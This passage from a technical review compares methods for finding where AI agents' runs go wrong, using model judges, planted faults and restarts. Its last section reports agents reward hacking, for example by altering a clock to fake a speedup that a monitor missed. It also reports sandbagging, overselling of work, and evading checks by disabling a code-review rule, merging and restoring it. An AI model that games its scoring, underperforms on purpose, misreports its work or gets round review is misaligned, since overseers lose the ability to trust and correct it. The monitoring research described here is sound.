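The test was in one respect harder for the judges than for the annotators, because each judge saw only what had happened up to the step in question, while the annotators could read the rest of the run. In one example, a judge flagged an intermediate coding step that the annotator considered reasonable. A monitor watching an agent work has a similar limit, whereas a LongRCA method can use everything that happened later.

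### Exact matches and near misses

Exact matching gives an answer one step away from the reference the same score as one a hundred steps away. This can be harsh when a log divides one action into several records. In the travel example from LongRCA Bench, the five hotel notes at steps 73 to 77 came from a single output and contain the same misreading of the price, but only step 73 counts as correct. A judge that names step 74 scores zero even though it has found the right misunderstanding.

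Allowing five steps either way fixes this case, since steps 68 to 78 would all count as correct. But it also accepts step 72, the search result, which contains no error by the agent. Someone trying to repair the agent might then investigate the search tool instead of the way the agent reads prices.

Allowing a tolerance of five steps also makes lucky guesses more likely. In a run of 145 steps, a random guess has a 0.7% chance of being exactly right and about a 7% chance of being within five steps. Both chances are higher in shorter runs. The weakest methods on the full benchmark gained about ten points from the tolerance, and many of those extra hits could be luck. On Who&When, the same tolerance can make the task trivial. The median run there has ten steps, and in a run of that length, a judge that always named the fifth step would never be more than five steps off.

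Requiring the right role as well removes some of the accidental hits. The scores below are from LongRCA-Mini.

| Method and model | Exact step | Within five steps | Within five steps and right role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 34.0% | 26.0% |
| ECHO, Kimi K3 | 20.5% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| RCTA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% |
| RCTA, Kimi K3 | 31.5% | 41.5% | 37.5% |

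With Kimi K3, RCTA leads ECHO by 11 points on exact matches, but by only 4.5 points when answers within five steps of the error count as correct. About a quarter of ECHO's answers in that range name the wrong role, compared with a tenth of RCTA's, so RCTA's lead grows to 9.5 points when the role must also be right. With Qwen3.5-35B, RCTA leads on exact matches, but ECHO leads by 26.5% to 25.0% when answers within five steps count.

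The right tolerance depends on how someone will use the answer. An automatic repair that restarts the agent just before the error needs an accurate position, because restarting even one step too late keeps the mistake. A developer reading the log can use an approximate answer. With RCTA and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full benchmark, a developer who read the named step and the five steps on either side would find the reference root cause in 37.4% of runs. In the other runs, reading a few more steps often wouldn't help, because RCTA's answers were an average of 38.6 steps from the reference.

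## How trajectory length and input format change a model judge's accuracy

Model judges are usually less accurate on longer trajectories. In LongRCA Bench, a judge that read the whole log in one prompt found the exact root-cause step in 21.4% of runs with up to 63 steps, but in 1.9% of runs with more than 220. However, long runs tend to come from different tasks than short ones. Some judges that read the log in segments lose much less accuracy on long runs.

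### Results by length

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. The judge labels each of the agent's messages as correct and useful (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1). Step accuracy is the share of labels that match the human annotators' labels. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge and the annotators place the first −1 at the same step, or both find none.

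On the longest quarter of runs in each task set, step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Even Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, which the paper describes as relatively stable, lost at least 10.8 points of first-error accuracy. First-error accuracy fell more partly because a longer run has more places where the first error could be. A random guess at its position is right 25% of the time in a four-step run and 6% of the time in a 16-step run.

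A judge that compares two runs at once has to read twice as much text. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs, each pair containing two runs on the same task, from which a judge has to choose the better one. General language models read both runs together, while scalar reward models score one run at a time. Accuracy was fairly steady for inputs below 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges were right less than half the time. It fell fastest for the judges that read both runs together.

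The evidence for this collapse is thin. The longest single run has 29,622 tokens, so an input can exceed 32,000 only if it contains both runs of a pair, and the average pair has about 6,500. Very few pairs can be that long. If there were ten, a judge choosing at random would get four or fewer right 38% of the time. Grouping the pairs by number of turns gives a different picture:

| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
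|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Language-model judges did better on the longest runs than on the shortest, and their lead over the scalar models was greatest there.

Accuracy declines more clearly with length in root-cause tests. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that traces how the steps of a run depend on one another. With GLM-5.2, the method found the exact root-cause step in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. The second group may be small, since 5 out of 29 runs would give 17.2%. LongRCA Bench has more than 200 runs in each length group. The table shows the share of its runs in which each of three methods, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step.

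| Recorded steps | Runs | Whole log in one prompt | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

RCTA, which reads the log in segments, loses almost half its accuracy between the first two groups and shows no further decline after that.

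### Whether length is the cause

Zhang and colleagues warn against treating these differences as the effect of length, because the groups contain different tasks. Runs average 55 steps in VitaBench and 59 in WebArena Verified, compared with 166 to 287 in the other three sources. VitaBench and WebArena Verified together have 285 runs, so they probably make up most of the group with the shortest runs.

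With the whole log in one prompt, the judge found 17.9% of the root causes in the two sources with short runs and 4.2% in the other three, a gap of about 14 points. The gap between the shortest length group and all longer runs is about 18 points. Most of the decline on longer runs could therefore come from the type of task, unless the tasks in the other three sources are harder to judge because their runs are longer.

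RCTA did best on SWE-bench Pro, the source with the longest runs, where it found 38.3% of root causes. One reason may be that agents in those runs give each other written instructions, which RCTA retrieves. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the retrieval step on 80 runs with such instructions. Exact accuracy fell by 26.8 points on the 41 runs where an instruction was the root cause and didn't change on the other 39.

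Comparing runs within one source removes some of these differences. The table compares the third of runs with the least text to the third with the most.

| Source | Whole log in one prompt | RCTA |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 10.1% → 1.3% | 21.5% → 17.5% |
| VitaBench | 38.9% → 11.1% | 41.7% → 11.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0% → 4.7% | 50.0% → 20.9% |
| WebArena Verified | 15.3% → 10.2% | 32.2% → 30.5% |

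Judges are usually less accurate when they have more text to read, but an agent may also write more when the task is harder. On VitaBench, whole-log accuracy had already fallen to 8.3% in the middle third of logs by length, which have 14,000 to 23,000 characters, or roughly 3,500 to 6,000 tokens. Current models can easily read that much, so these runs were probably harder to judge for some reason other than length.

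The number of steps after the root cause had no consistent effect on accuracy. In TravelPlanner, RCTA's accuracy was 16.3% on the third of runs with the fewest later steps and 21.4% on the third with the most.

In AgentProcessBench, the mix of correct and incorrect steps could explain some of the decline. Failed runs are longer than successful ones in three of its four task sets, and they contain more incorrect steps. Even the strongest judges tend to label too many steps as correct, so they make more mistakes on these runs. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of correct steps and 60% of incorrect ones, regardless of run length. If the share of correct steps falls from 60% to 40%, its overall accuracy drops from 78% to 72%.

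Across the task sets, step accuracy doesn't fall with length at all. These are the results for the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning:

| Task set | Average steps per run | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (encyclopedia questions) | 4 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 7 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 10 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

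The two sets with the longest runs also have the largest shares of correct steps, which may be why step accuracy is highest there.

Judges also differ in how much accuracy they lose on longer trajectories. In Plan-RewardBench, the harder multi-turn planning runs average 21 turns and the easier ones 12. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 64.0% on the easier pairs of runs to 45.8% on the harder ones, while Qwen-Plus scored about 68% on both. The harder tasks also have more complex constraints, so GPT-5's drop can't be attributed to length alone. There are only 73 harder pairs, so each score on them is uncertain by about 11 points.

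Noisier labels may add to the decline. Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed less on the critical step in long coding runs than in shorter customer-service runs. A panel of models produced Plan-RewardBench's labels, and when people checked a sample, they agreed with each other least on complex planning.

A direct test would change only the length of a run. In the refund example, a researcher could add 100 harmless file listings after step 4 and ask the same judge for the root cause before and after. None of these four studies does this. Wang and colleagues cite Long-RewardBench, on which many reward models got substantially worse as inputs grew, but that benchmark tests judgments of single responses. They also note that such studies often lengthen the input artificially. A judge may find it easier to ignore this padding than real agent steps, any of which could matter. Trimming a real run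 is riskier than padding it, because a deleted step may contain the evidence that rules out another cause.

### Whole runs, single steps and segments

Comparing input formats avoids some of these problems, because each judge reads the same runs. The results below are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Deng and colleagues ran on Who&When's short runs and Zhang and colleagues ran on LongRCA-Mini, whose runs average 162 steps.

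| Format | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within one step | Who&When, within three steps | LongRCA-Mini, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | 14.7% | 46.2% | 72.8% | 11.5% |
| Step by step | 22.3% | 41.8% | 60.9% | 10.5% |
| Repeated halving | 34.8% | 46.7% | 64.7% | 10.0% |

On the short runs, the whole-log judge was the best of the three formats at finding the right area and the worst at naming the exact step. Its score tripled when answers one step away also counted, so it may often have miscounted the steps. Zhang and colleagues got at least 30.4% exact accuracy from a whole-log prompt on the same runs with the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so details such as how the prompt numbers the steps may matter more than the choice of model. On the long runs, judges rarely found the exact step, and their accuracy was about the same in all three formats.

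A judge that reads one step at a time can't see whether the agent later repaired an error, and its false alarms add up over the run. If the judge reads the whole trajectory, it has the necessary evidence but must find it among thousands of irrelevant lines. Deng and colleagues try to avoid both problems by giving the model the full text of one segment and summaries of all the others. The earlier summaries show where information came from, and the later ones show whether the agent used or corrected it.

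On Who&When with GLM-5.2, this method found the exact step in 52.7% of runs. Treating each run as a single segment reduced that to 44.6%. Removing the links that show how an error spread reduced it further, to 40.2%, although the final model still had the same candidate steps and their text. As with RCTA, giving the model the relevant passages wasn't enough for it to find the step reliably.

#### Judging each screenshot separately

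In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) compared two formats for judging phone agents. Each task has 8.4 criteria on average. GPT-5.4 Mini either read the whole run or judged each screenshot separately. When it judged screenshots separately, a criterion counted as met if any screenshot seemed to meet it.

The screenshot judge passed 188 criteria that people had marked as unmet, while the whole-run judge passed 79. The screenshot judge's κ with the human labels was 0.51 to 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the whole-run judge. If this comparison used the same 128 runs as the main validation, people marked roughly 320 criteria as unmet, so the screenshot judge passed almost 60% of them and the whole-run judge about a quarter.

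The rule for combining verdicts probably explains much of the difference, because wrong passes on single screenshots add up over a run just as false flags on single steps do. The rule also ignores later changes. If an agent selects a restaurant table for 7 PM, as the user asked, and then switches to 8 PM before booking, the earlier screenshot still meets the criterion.

A judge can look at screenshots one by one without this problem if it then scores each criterion using the relevant screenshots together, as Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier does. Jang and colleagues found the whole-run format sufficient for runs of at most 50 steps, but it may work less well on longer tasks.

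More input can also hurt a small model. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 Mini completed 26% of tasks as an agent when it saw only screenshots, but 16% when it received about 3,100 extra tokens per step describing the interface. The larger Claude and GPT models improved in the second condition. The agents also had different actions available in that condition, and acting isn't the same as judging, but the extra input may have overloaded the small model in a similar way.

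#### Carrying earlier errors forward

A judge that reads the whole run still has to decide how an early mistake affects later steps. AgentProcessBench marks a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier error that the agent hasn't corrected. Fan and colleagues had models use this rule to choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA question, then had them judge every step independently.

| Judge | Right answers with the rule | Judging each step independently |
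|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps judges that can reliably follow an error through a run. A weaker judge that wrongly flags an early step may then reject sound work that depends on it. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the differences are only two, seven and three questions.

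### Limits on size and cost

A judge can read a whole run at once only if the run fits into one request. The average log in LongRCA Bench has about 182,000 characters (roughly 45,000 tokens), and the longest has 1.2 million (roughly 300,000 tokens). Size limits restricted the OSWorld-Pro test, whose runs include screenshots, to GPT-5.6 models. They also left o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without scores on TRAIL's coding logs.

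Splitting the log avoids this limit but requires more model calls. RCTA starts a new segment when the next step would make the current one longer than 32,000 characters. It makes one call per segment and two more at the end, so a log of average length takes at least 8 calls and a typical SWE-bench Pro log takes about 17. DeFA averaged 8.7 calls even on the short Who&When runs.

Judging step by step can require a model to read far more text than judging the whole log at once. If the judge rereads everything so far before each decision, it reads the equivalent of 73 complete logs over a run of 145 equally long steps. Giving it only the last few steps would reduce the reading, but might leave out the instruction or tool result that shows why a step is wrong.

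Zhang and colleagues didn't give the methods equal computation, so some of RCTA's lead over the whole-log prompt may come from using more of it. A fairer comparison would let the whole-log judge use as much computation as RCTA by reading the run several times and combining its answers.

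## Tests with planted faults and re-run trajectories

Most of the scores in the last three sections depend on reference labels from people or models who read the runs, and people often disagree about which step caused a failure. Two kinds of experiment avoid this problem because they don't need a reader's opinion to establish the facts. Researchers can plant an error in a correct run, so they know exactly where it is, or restart an agent from several points in a failed run and count how often it still succeeds.

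### Faults that a judge flags without seeing them

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk for refund requests. A script handles each case correctly in six steps: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays or escalates, and replies. To make each faulty run, Mohammadi changed one step of a correct run and replayed the edited calls, so the simulator produced the results that followed. The correct run is the faulty run's clean parent. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

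Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One read only the request and the final reply, while the other read the whole run and was told to check each step against the desk's procedure.

| Planted fault | Reply-only judge: flagged | Paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
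| Requests the policy for an invented item code | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Pays without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Pays the wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before acting | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The first four faults didn't change a word of the reply, so the reply-only judge received the same text for each faulty run as for its clean parent and couldn't detect the fault. It still flagged 109 of these 200 runs. Its recall alone would suggest that it catches three quarters of the wrong payments.

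Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, corrects for this:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

In 50 runs, the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, and the judge flagged 17 of them (34%). If the judge gives the same verdict on the same text, it also flags the clean parents of those 17 runs, so its paired discrimination is 34% − 34% = 0. Mohammadi had verdicts on the clean parents for 151 of the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, and in all 151 pairs the judge gave the parent and the faulty run the same verdict.

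Paired discrimination is recall minus the false-positive rate, which is the same as s + c − 1 in the Rogan-Gladen correction, but measured on matched runs. Matching matters because the judge flagged some kinds of clean run more often than others: 23 of the 34 that ended in a refund, 10 of the 16 in which the shop had already refunded the order, and none of the other 50. The agent can only pay the wrong amount in a case that calls for a refund, so the judge's recall on that fault was bound to look high.

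Mohammadi repeated the test in October with a newer version of the software that runs the model. With the same information, the reply-only judge flagged only 20 to 26% of the runs with each of these four faults, but its paired discrimination was still zero.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six open-weight judges on 416 faulty clinical runs and their correct counterparts. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't tell a faulty run from a correct one when the error left the answer unchanged. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. The judges combined with a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors.

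### What changes when the judge checks each step

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision could therefore be from 55% to 100%.

A judge that sees the whole run can still miss faults. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on these 200 faults was 0.69. It caught every payment made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented item codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

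Even when instructed to check each step, the judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In one run, the agent falsely told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, and the judge approved all six steps with 92% confidence. The judge caught the invented voucher in all 8 runs that included it, but caught only one of the 42 runs with the other three invented sentences. Its 18% recall on this fault therefore depends mostly on how often the voucher appeared. In 11 of its misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. Checking each claim in the reply separately might help, but Mohammadi didn't test this.

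A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99%, but it couldn't tell faulty runs from clean ones. It named the right step in 75% of the faulty runs it flagged. Benchmarks such as LongRCA Bench and Who&When contain only failed runs, so a judge like this could get a respectable score on them for locating errors and still be useless for deciding which runs to review.

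### Comparing a run with a damaged copy

Another way to use planted faults is to show a judge two versions of a run and ask which is better. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes nine changes to a correct trajectory:

- alter the value of an argument in a tool call
- replace a tool's name with another from the same run
- insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- remove a required argument
- add a meaningless argument
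- remove an intermediate step
- alter a tool's result
- cut the run off halfway
- repeat steps at the end, making the run longer without improving it

The judge sees each pair in both orders, which reveals any preference for the version that comes first. KC measures length preference by counting how often the judge prefers the run with repeated steps. To measure missed tool errors, it separately counts how often the judge prefers the original to a version with a wrong or missing argument and to a version that calls an invented tool.

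KC reports results only for text answers in four languages, judged by a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and none for any of these changes to agent runs. In English, the model preferred the original answer to the damaged one 81.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% in Swahili. It preferred padded answers in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. The paper's text reports a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili on a combined reliability score, but the scores in its table, 0.714 and 0.550, differ by 16 points.

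The agent version also assumes that the original run is always better, but removing an unnecessary step could improve a run. The method appears to edit the record without running the tools again, so a weather request for "siraP" could still return the weather in Paris, which would make the error easy to spot. The judge sees both versions side by side, which is easier than checking a new run with no correct copy to compare it with.

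Another test tool, *Judge Reliability Harness*, also makes edits that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as rewording or reformatting. In preliminary tests on four benchmarks, including one on agent behaviour, none of the four judges was reliable in every setting.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 handle 60 support cases as the agent. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the planted stops, the agent's last message said it was still looking into the request. In the seven natural failures that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the case. The comparison is small, and the same model acted as agent and judge, but it suggests that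 recall on planted faults can greatly overstate recall on natural ones.

False alarms may also be more common on natural runs. All the clean runs follow the same six-step script. A rule requiring exactly that order caught all 50 repeated lookups without flagging a clean run, but it flagged 27 of the 47 natural runs that the original checker had passed. The step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47 runs, all of which had a repeated call. These repeated calls may be real faults that the original checker missed, because it can't detect a wrong choice of tool.

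Planting a fault can also leave clues that a natural error wouldn't. In 75 of Mohammadi's runs, the agent paid too much but told the customer the correct amount, so the judge could spot the mismatch. When the model acted as the agent, it always reported the amount it had paid.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in Who&When Pro, a benchmark with planted errors, the recorded reasoning stops at the error in 311 runs from one agent system. A judge could find the right step in these runs by noticing where the reasoning ends, without understanding the mistake.

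### Restarting the agent from each step

When an agent fails without a planted fault, the position of the error isn't known in advance. To locate it, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart the agent from successive points in the failed run. They restore the files and message history as they were after step t and let the agent continue several times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success from that point.

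Suppose a researcher does this 20 times from each point of the refund run, with these invented results:

| Restart from | Successes out of 20 | V | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 14 | 0.70 | |
| After step 1, list the folder | 14 | 0.70 | 0 |
| After step 2, open the first 20 lines | 6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After step 3, write the script | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After step 4, run the script | 4 | 0.20 | 0 |
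| After step 5, compare row counts | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| After step 6, write the total | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| After step 7, reopen the report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drop at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). In a failed run, the drops add up to the initial chance of success, here 0.70. The largest drop comes at step 2, when the agent sees 20 rows in euros. In most continuations from there, it assumes the whole file is in euros. It makes the mistake at step 3, but by then it is already likely to fail.

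Shen and colleagues measured how the chance of success changed over 47 failed runs by a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. They first ran the agent eight times on each of 150 software bugs and chose failures on bugs that it fixed in two to six of those attempts. They continued each failed run eight times from every fifth or tenth step, then added more continuations around the largest drops in the chance of success. They also measured this chance just before and after the steps that judges had labelled as the first mistake. Their "point of no return" is the first step from which they could be 95% confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%.

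#### Where readers placed the first mistake

Four OpenAI models read all 47 failed runs and named the earliest mistake in each. A human annotator with a software background and Claude Opus 5.5 read a subset of 40 runs, 30 failed and 10 successful, without knowing the outcomes. The table shows where their labels fell relative to the largest drop. The second row is a tally of the labels published for each run.

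| Reader | Failed runs | Before the drop | At the drop | After it, up to the point of no return | After the point of no return | "No mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four model judges | 47 | 67 | 7 | 45 | 43 | 26 |
| Four model judges, subset only | 30 | 36 | 2 | 30 | 36 | 16 |
| Human annotator | 30 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 |

Of the human annotator's 23 labels, 18 came after the drop, too late to mark it, compared with 66 of the judges' 104 labels on the same runs. The human flagged only one of the ten successful runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each flagged eight and Claude flagged none. The prompt defined an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome, so a mistake that the agent later repaired shouldn't have counted.

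Some of the mismatch between the judges' picks and the measured step comes from the measurement itself. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of their procedure, it found the exact step with the largest drop in 28% of cases and came within three steps in 47%, so even a perfect judge would often miss the measured step. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each picked a step within three of the measured one in 15 of the 47 runs, and the human did so in 5 of 30.

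A more direct test, which doesn't require finding the largest drop, is whether the agent's measured chance of success fell at the labelled step. It didn't fall for 107 of the judges' 162 labels (66%), or for 5 of the 10 human labels that the researchers tested. Those steps may still have had an effect, since most of these estimates rest on as few as 16 continuations on each side. If the true chance fell from 40% to 30%, a test of that size would show no drop about a third of the time. Also, after the point of no return, the chance of success is already too low to fall much further.

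The pattern was similar with a smaller agent, Qwen3.5-9B. The judges chose the point of the largest drop in only 14 of their 240 answers on its 60 failed runs.

### The step that looks wrong and the step where the chance falls

In one coding run, the agent had confirmed a spacing bug in a plotting library and read the relevant code. Of 32 continuations from that point, 9 succeeded. The agent then searched for a different part of the code, believing the bug was there. The search itself was harmless, but none of the 32 continuations from that step succeeded. Three judges marked the point 11 steps after the search, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The human annotator marked a point three steps later.

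In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit, usually at a step where the agent only read something. Readers look for evidence of a mistake, which may not appear until the agent acts on a wrong idea. In 30 of the runs, no single step accounted for half of the total loss, so the question of which one step was decisive may have no good answer.

But a label can be useful even if the chance of success doesn't fall at the labeled step. The curve compares each action with what the same agent usually does, so if the agent nearly always makes a certain mistake, its chance of success is already low before the mistake happens. This is why the drop at step 3 in the refund example is small, even though the missing currency conversion is still what a developer needs to fix.

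Researchers can test whether a diagnosis is useful by correcting the suspected step and letting the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026) counts a diagnosis as right if the correction leads to success. It also calls for a comparison without the correction, because the agent may succeed on a second try anyway. In the refund example, the agent succeeds 30% of the time when restarted after step 2 without help. If supplying a correct script at step 3 raised this to 90%, the correction would add 60 percentage points, even though the drop measured at that step was only 10 points.

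Few researchers study agent failures by restoring a working intermediate state and continuing with the same agent. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that ran such a test, and the other found three.

#### Whether the labels help a restart

Shen and colleagues also estimated that using their curves to decide when to restart a run would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a judge's label would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. This comparison favours the curves because it assumes that a developer using them never restarts a run that was going to succeed, but it penalises the judges for every successful run they flag.

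Among the failed runs, restarting at the step where GPT-6.1 Sol places the mistake would rescue 32%, slightly more than the 29% rescued by restarting at points chosen from the curves. Restarting every failed run at step 10 would rescue 37%, because an early restart leaves the agent more of its step budget. The judge's main weakness in this test is therefore that it flags successful runs, not that it misplaces the mistake in failed ones.

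### Cost and the runs that can't be repeated

Each curve took an average of 331 continuations, for a total of 15,576 across the 47 runs. The judges' labels, including repeat readings, cost $53 in total. A reduced procedure with 147 continuations per run found the exact step in only 16% of simulated cases.

The method also needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves, because if a run was almost certain to fail from the start, no step can lower its chance of success much. Only 21 of the 150 bugs qualified. The researchers could reproduce 70 of the 94 runs they tried, and in most of the others, commands gave different output when repeated. Those runs took place in isolated containers, but if an agent has sent emails or changed a live website, it may be impossible to restore the earlier state.

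Each continuation had only the steps left from the original limit of 100, and 31% of them used up those steps. In four of ten runs checked, giving continuations the full step budget moved the largest drop in the chance of success to a later step. A low chance of success late in a run can therefore mean that the agent had too few steps left to finish a task it could otherwise have solved.

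## Reviews of real transcripts by evaluators and developers

Planted faults and restarts only work for tasks that researchers can run again. Evaluators and developers also have to judge runs that happened once, such as a developer's coding session or a test in which agents broke out of their limits, and nobody has a list of the faults in these runs to check against. Reviewers usually have a model search the transcripts for suspicious behaviour and then read some of what it flags. They see faults that nobody planted, in runs longer than any in a benchmark, but they seldom know how many faults the model missed.

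### METR's labelled transcripts

In October 2025, METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. METR had begun using language models to monitor its evaluations for behaviour that could distort the results, and it needed labelled runs to test these monitors. It was mainly concerned about reward hacking, where an agent exploits the task or its scoring instead of doing the work, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately underperforms.

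METR looked for examples by searching its existing runs for anomalous scores and keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", and by having models classify some transcripts. It found no natural cases of the more serious kinds of sandbagging, so it also instructed models to underperform. Agents often mentioned these instructions in their reasoning, so METR had another model edit the mentions out. People reviewed every run labelled as bad behaviour, but only some of the others.

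| Part of MALT | Runs | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Natural runs with a labelled behaviour | 171 | Yes |
| Runs in which METR prompted the behaviour | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign runs | 1,014 | Yes |
| Runs presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

From the reviewed runs, METR estimates that 6% of the labels on the unreviewed runs are wrong. That would mean about 490 runs have some unlabelled behaviour. METR had found 171 natural examples, so its searches would have caught only about a quarter of the natural cases. The real share could be quite different, because the reviewed runs may not be typical of the rest. Many of the missed cases may be mild, such as an agent hard-coding a solution.

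METR tested its monitors only on reviewed runs. Each monitor read a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated for context, and rated it from 0 to 10. A monitor's score for a behaviour is the chance that it rates a run with that behaviour higher than a benign run. The top scores were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. The best monitor used GPT-5.

METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of benign runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. But if 1% of runs contained reward hacking, only about 15% of the flagged runs would actually contain it.

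The 87% is probably too high for new runs, because it covers only the cases METR found, some of them with the help of similar models. During its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used other methods to find a few obvious reward hacks that the monitors had missed. In one run, an agent was supposed to speed up some code but instead changed the clock so that elapsed time looked a thousand times shorter. The monitor, o4-mini, rated the run 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

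The sandbagging result is weaker evidence because it comes mostly from agents that had been told to underperform and often did so obviously. METR warns that real sandbagging could look just like a weaker model's honest work, in which case no reader could detect it from one transcript.

These scores are for models from 2025. The closest later figure is GPT-6 Astra's recall on unfaithful claims in coding agents' work reports, which was also 87%. Checking a claim against the record is a narrower task, but the later figure is a better measure of recall because people had labelled those claims whether or not a model had flagged them.

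### Misbehaviour in developers' coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research organisation Transluce, measured overselling and monitor evasion in 8,600 sessions from ordinary use. Overselling is when an agent's messages make its work sound more complete or better tested than the record supports. Monitor evasion is when an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. About half the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, the public collection that the studies of self-reports also used, and the rest came from Transluce's staff.

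Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript using a detailed rubric for each behaviour, and marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent removed the rule requiring someone to review its code, merged the code into the main branch, and then restored the rule.

| Behaviour | Source of sessions | Sessions judged | Flagged | Flagged as severe |
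|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling | Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion | Transluce | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

#### How people checked the flags

People were most involved in developing the rubrics. Claude Fable drafted each one from a short description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote it where necessary. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe flag and decide whether to overturn it. Where the two models disagreed, people reviewed the case and revised the rubric.

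Transluce doesn't report how often human reviewers agreed with the flags, so the precision of the published rates is unknown. The spot checks can't have covered many severe cases. At the final rates, 100 random SWE-chat sessions would contain about two severe cases of each behaviour, although earlier versions of the rubrics may have flagged more.

The second model provided some protection against false alarms, but less than an independent reader would have. It was given the first model's verdict before giving its own, and the two models' errors were strongly correlated when other researchers had them compare answers. If both models made the same mistake about a session, no disagreement brought it to a person's attention.

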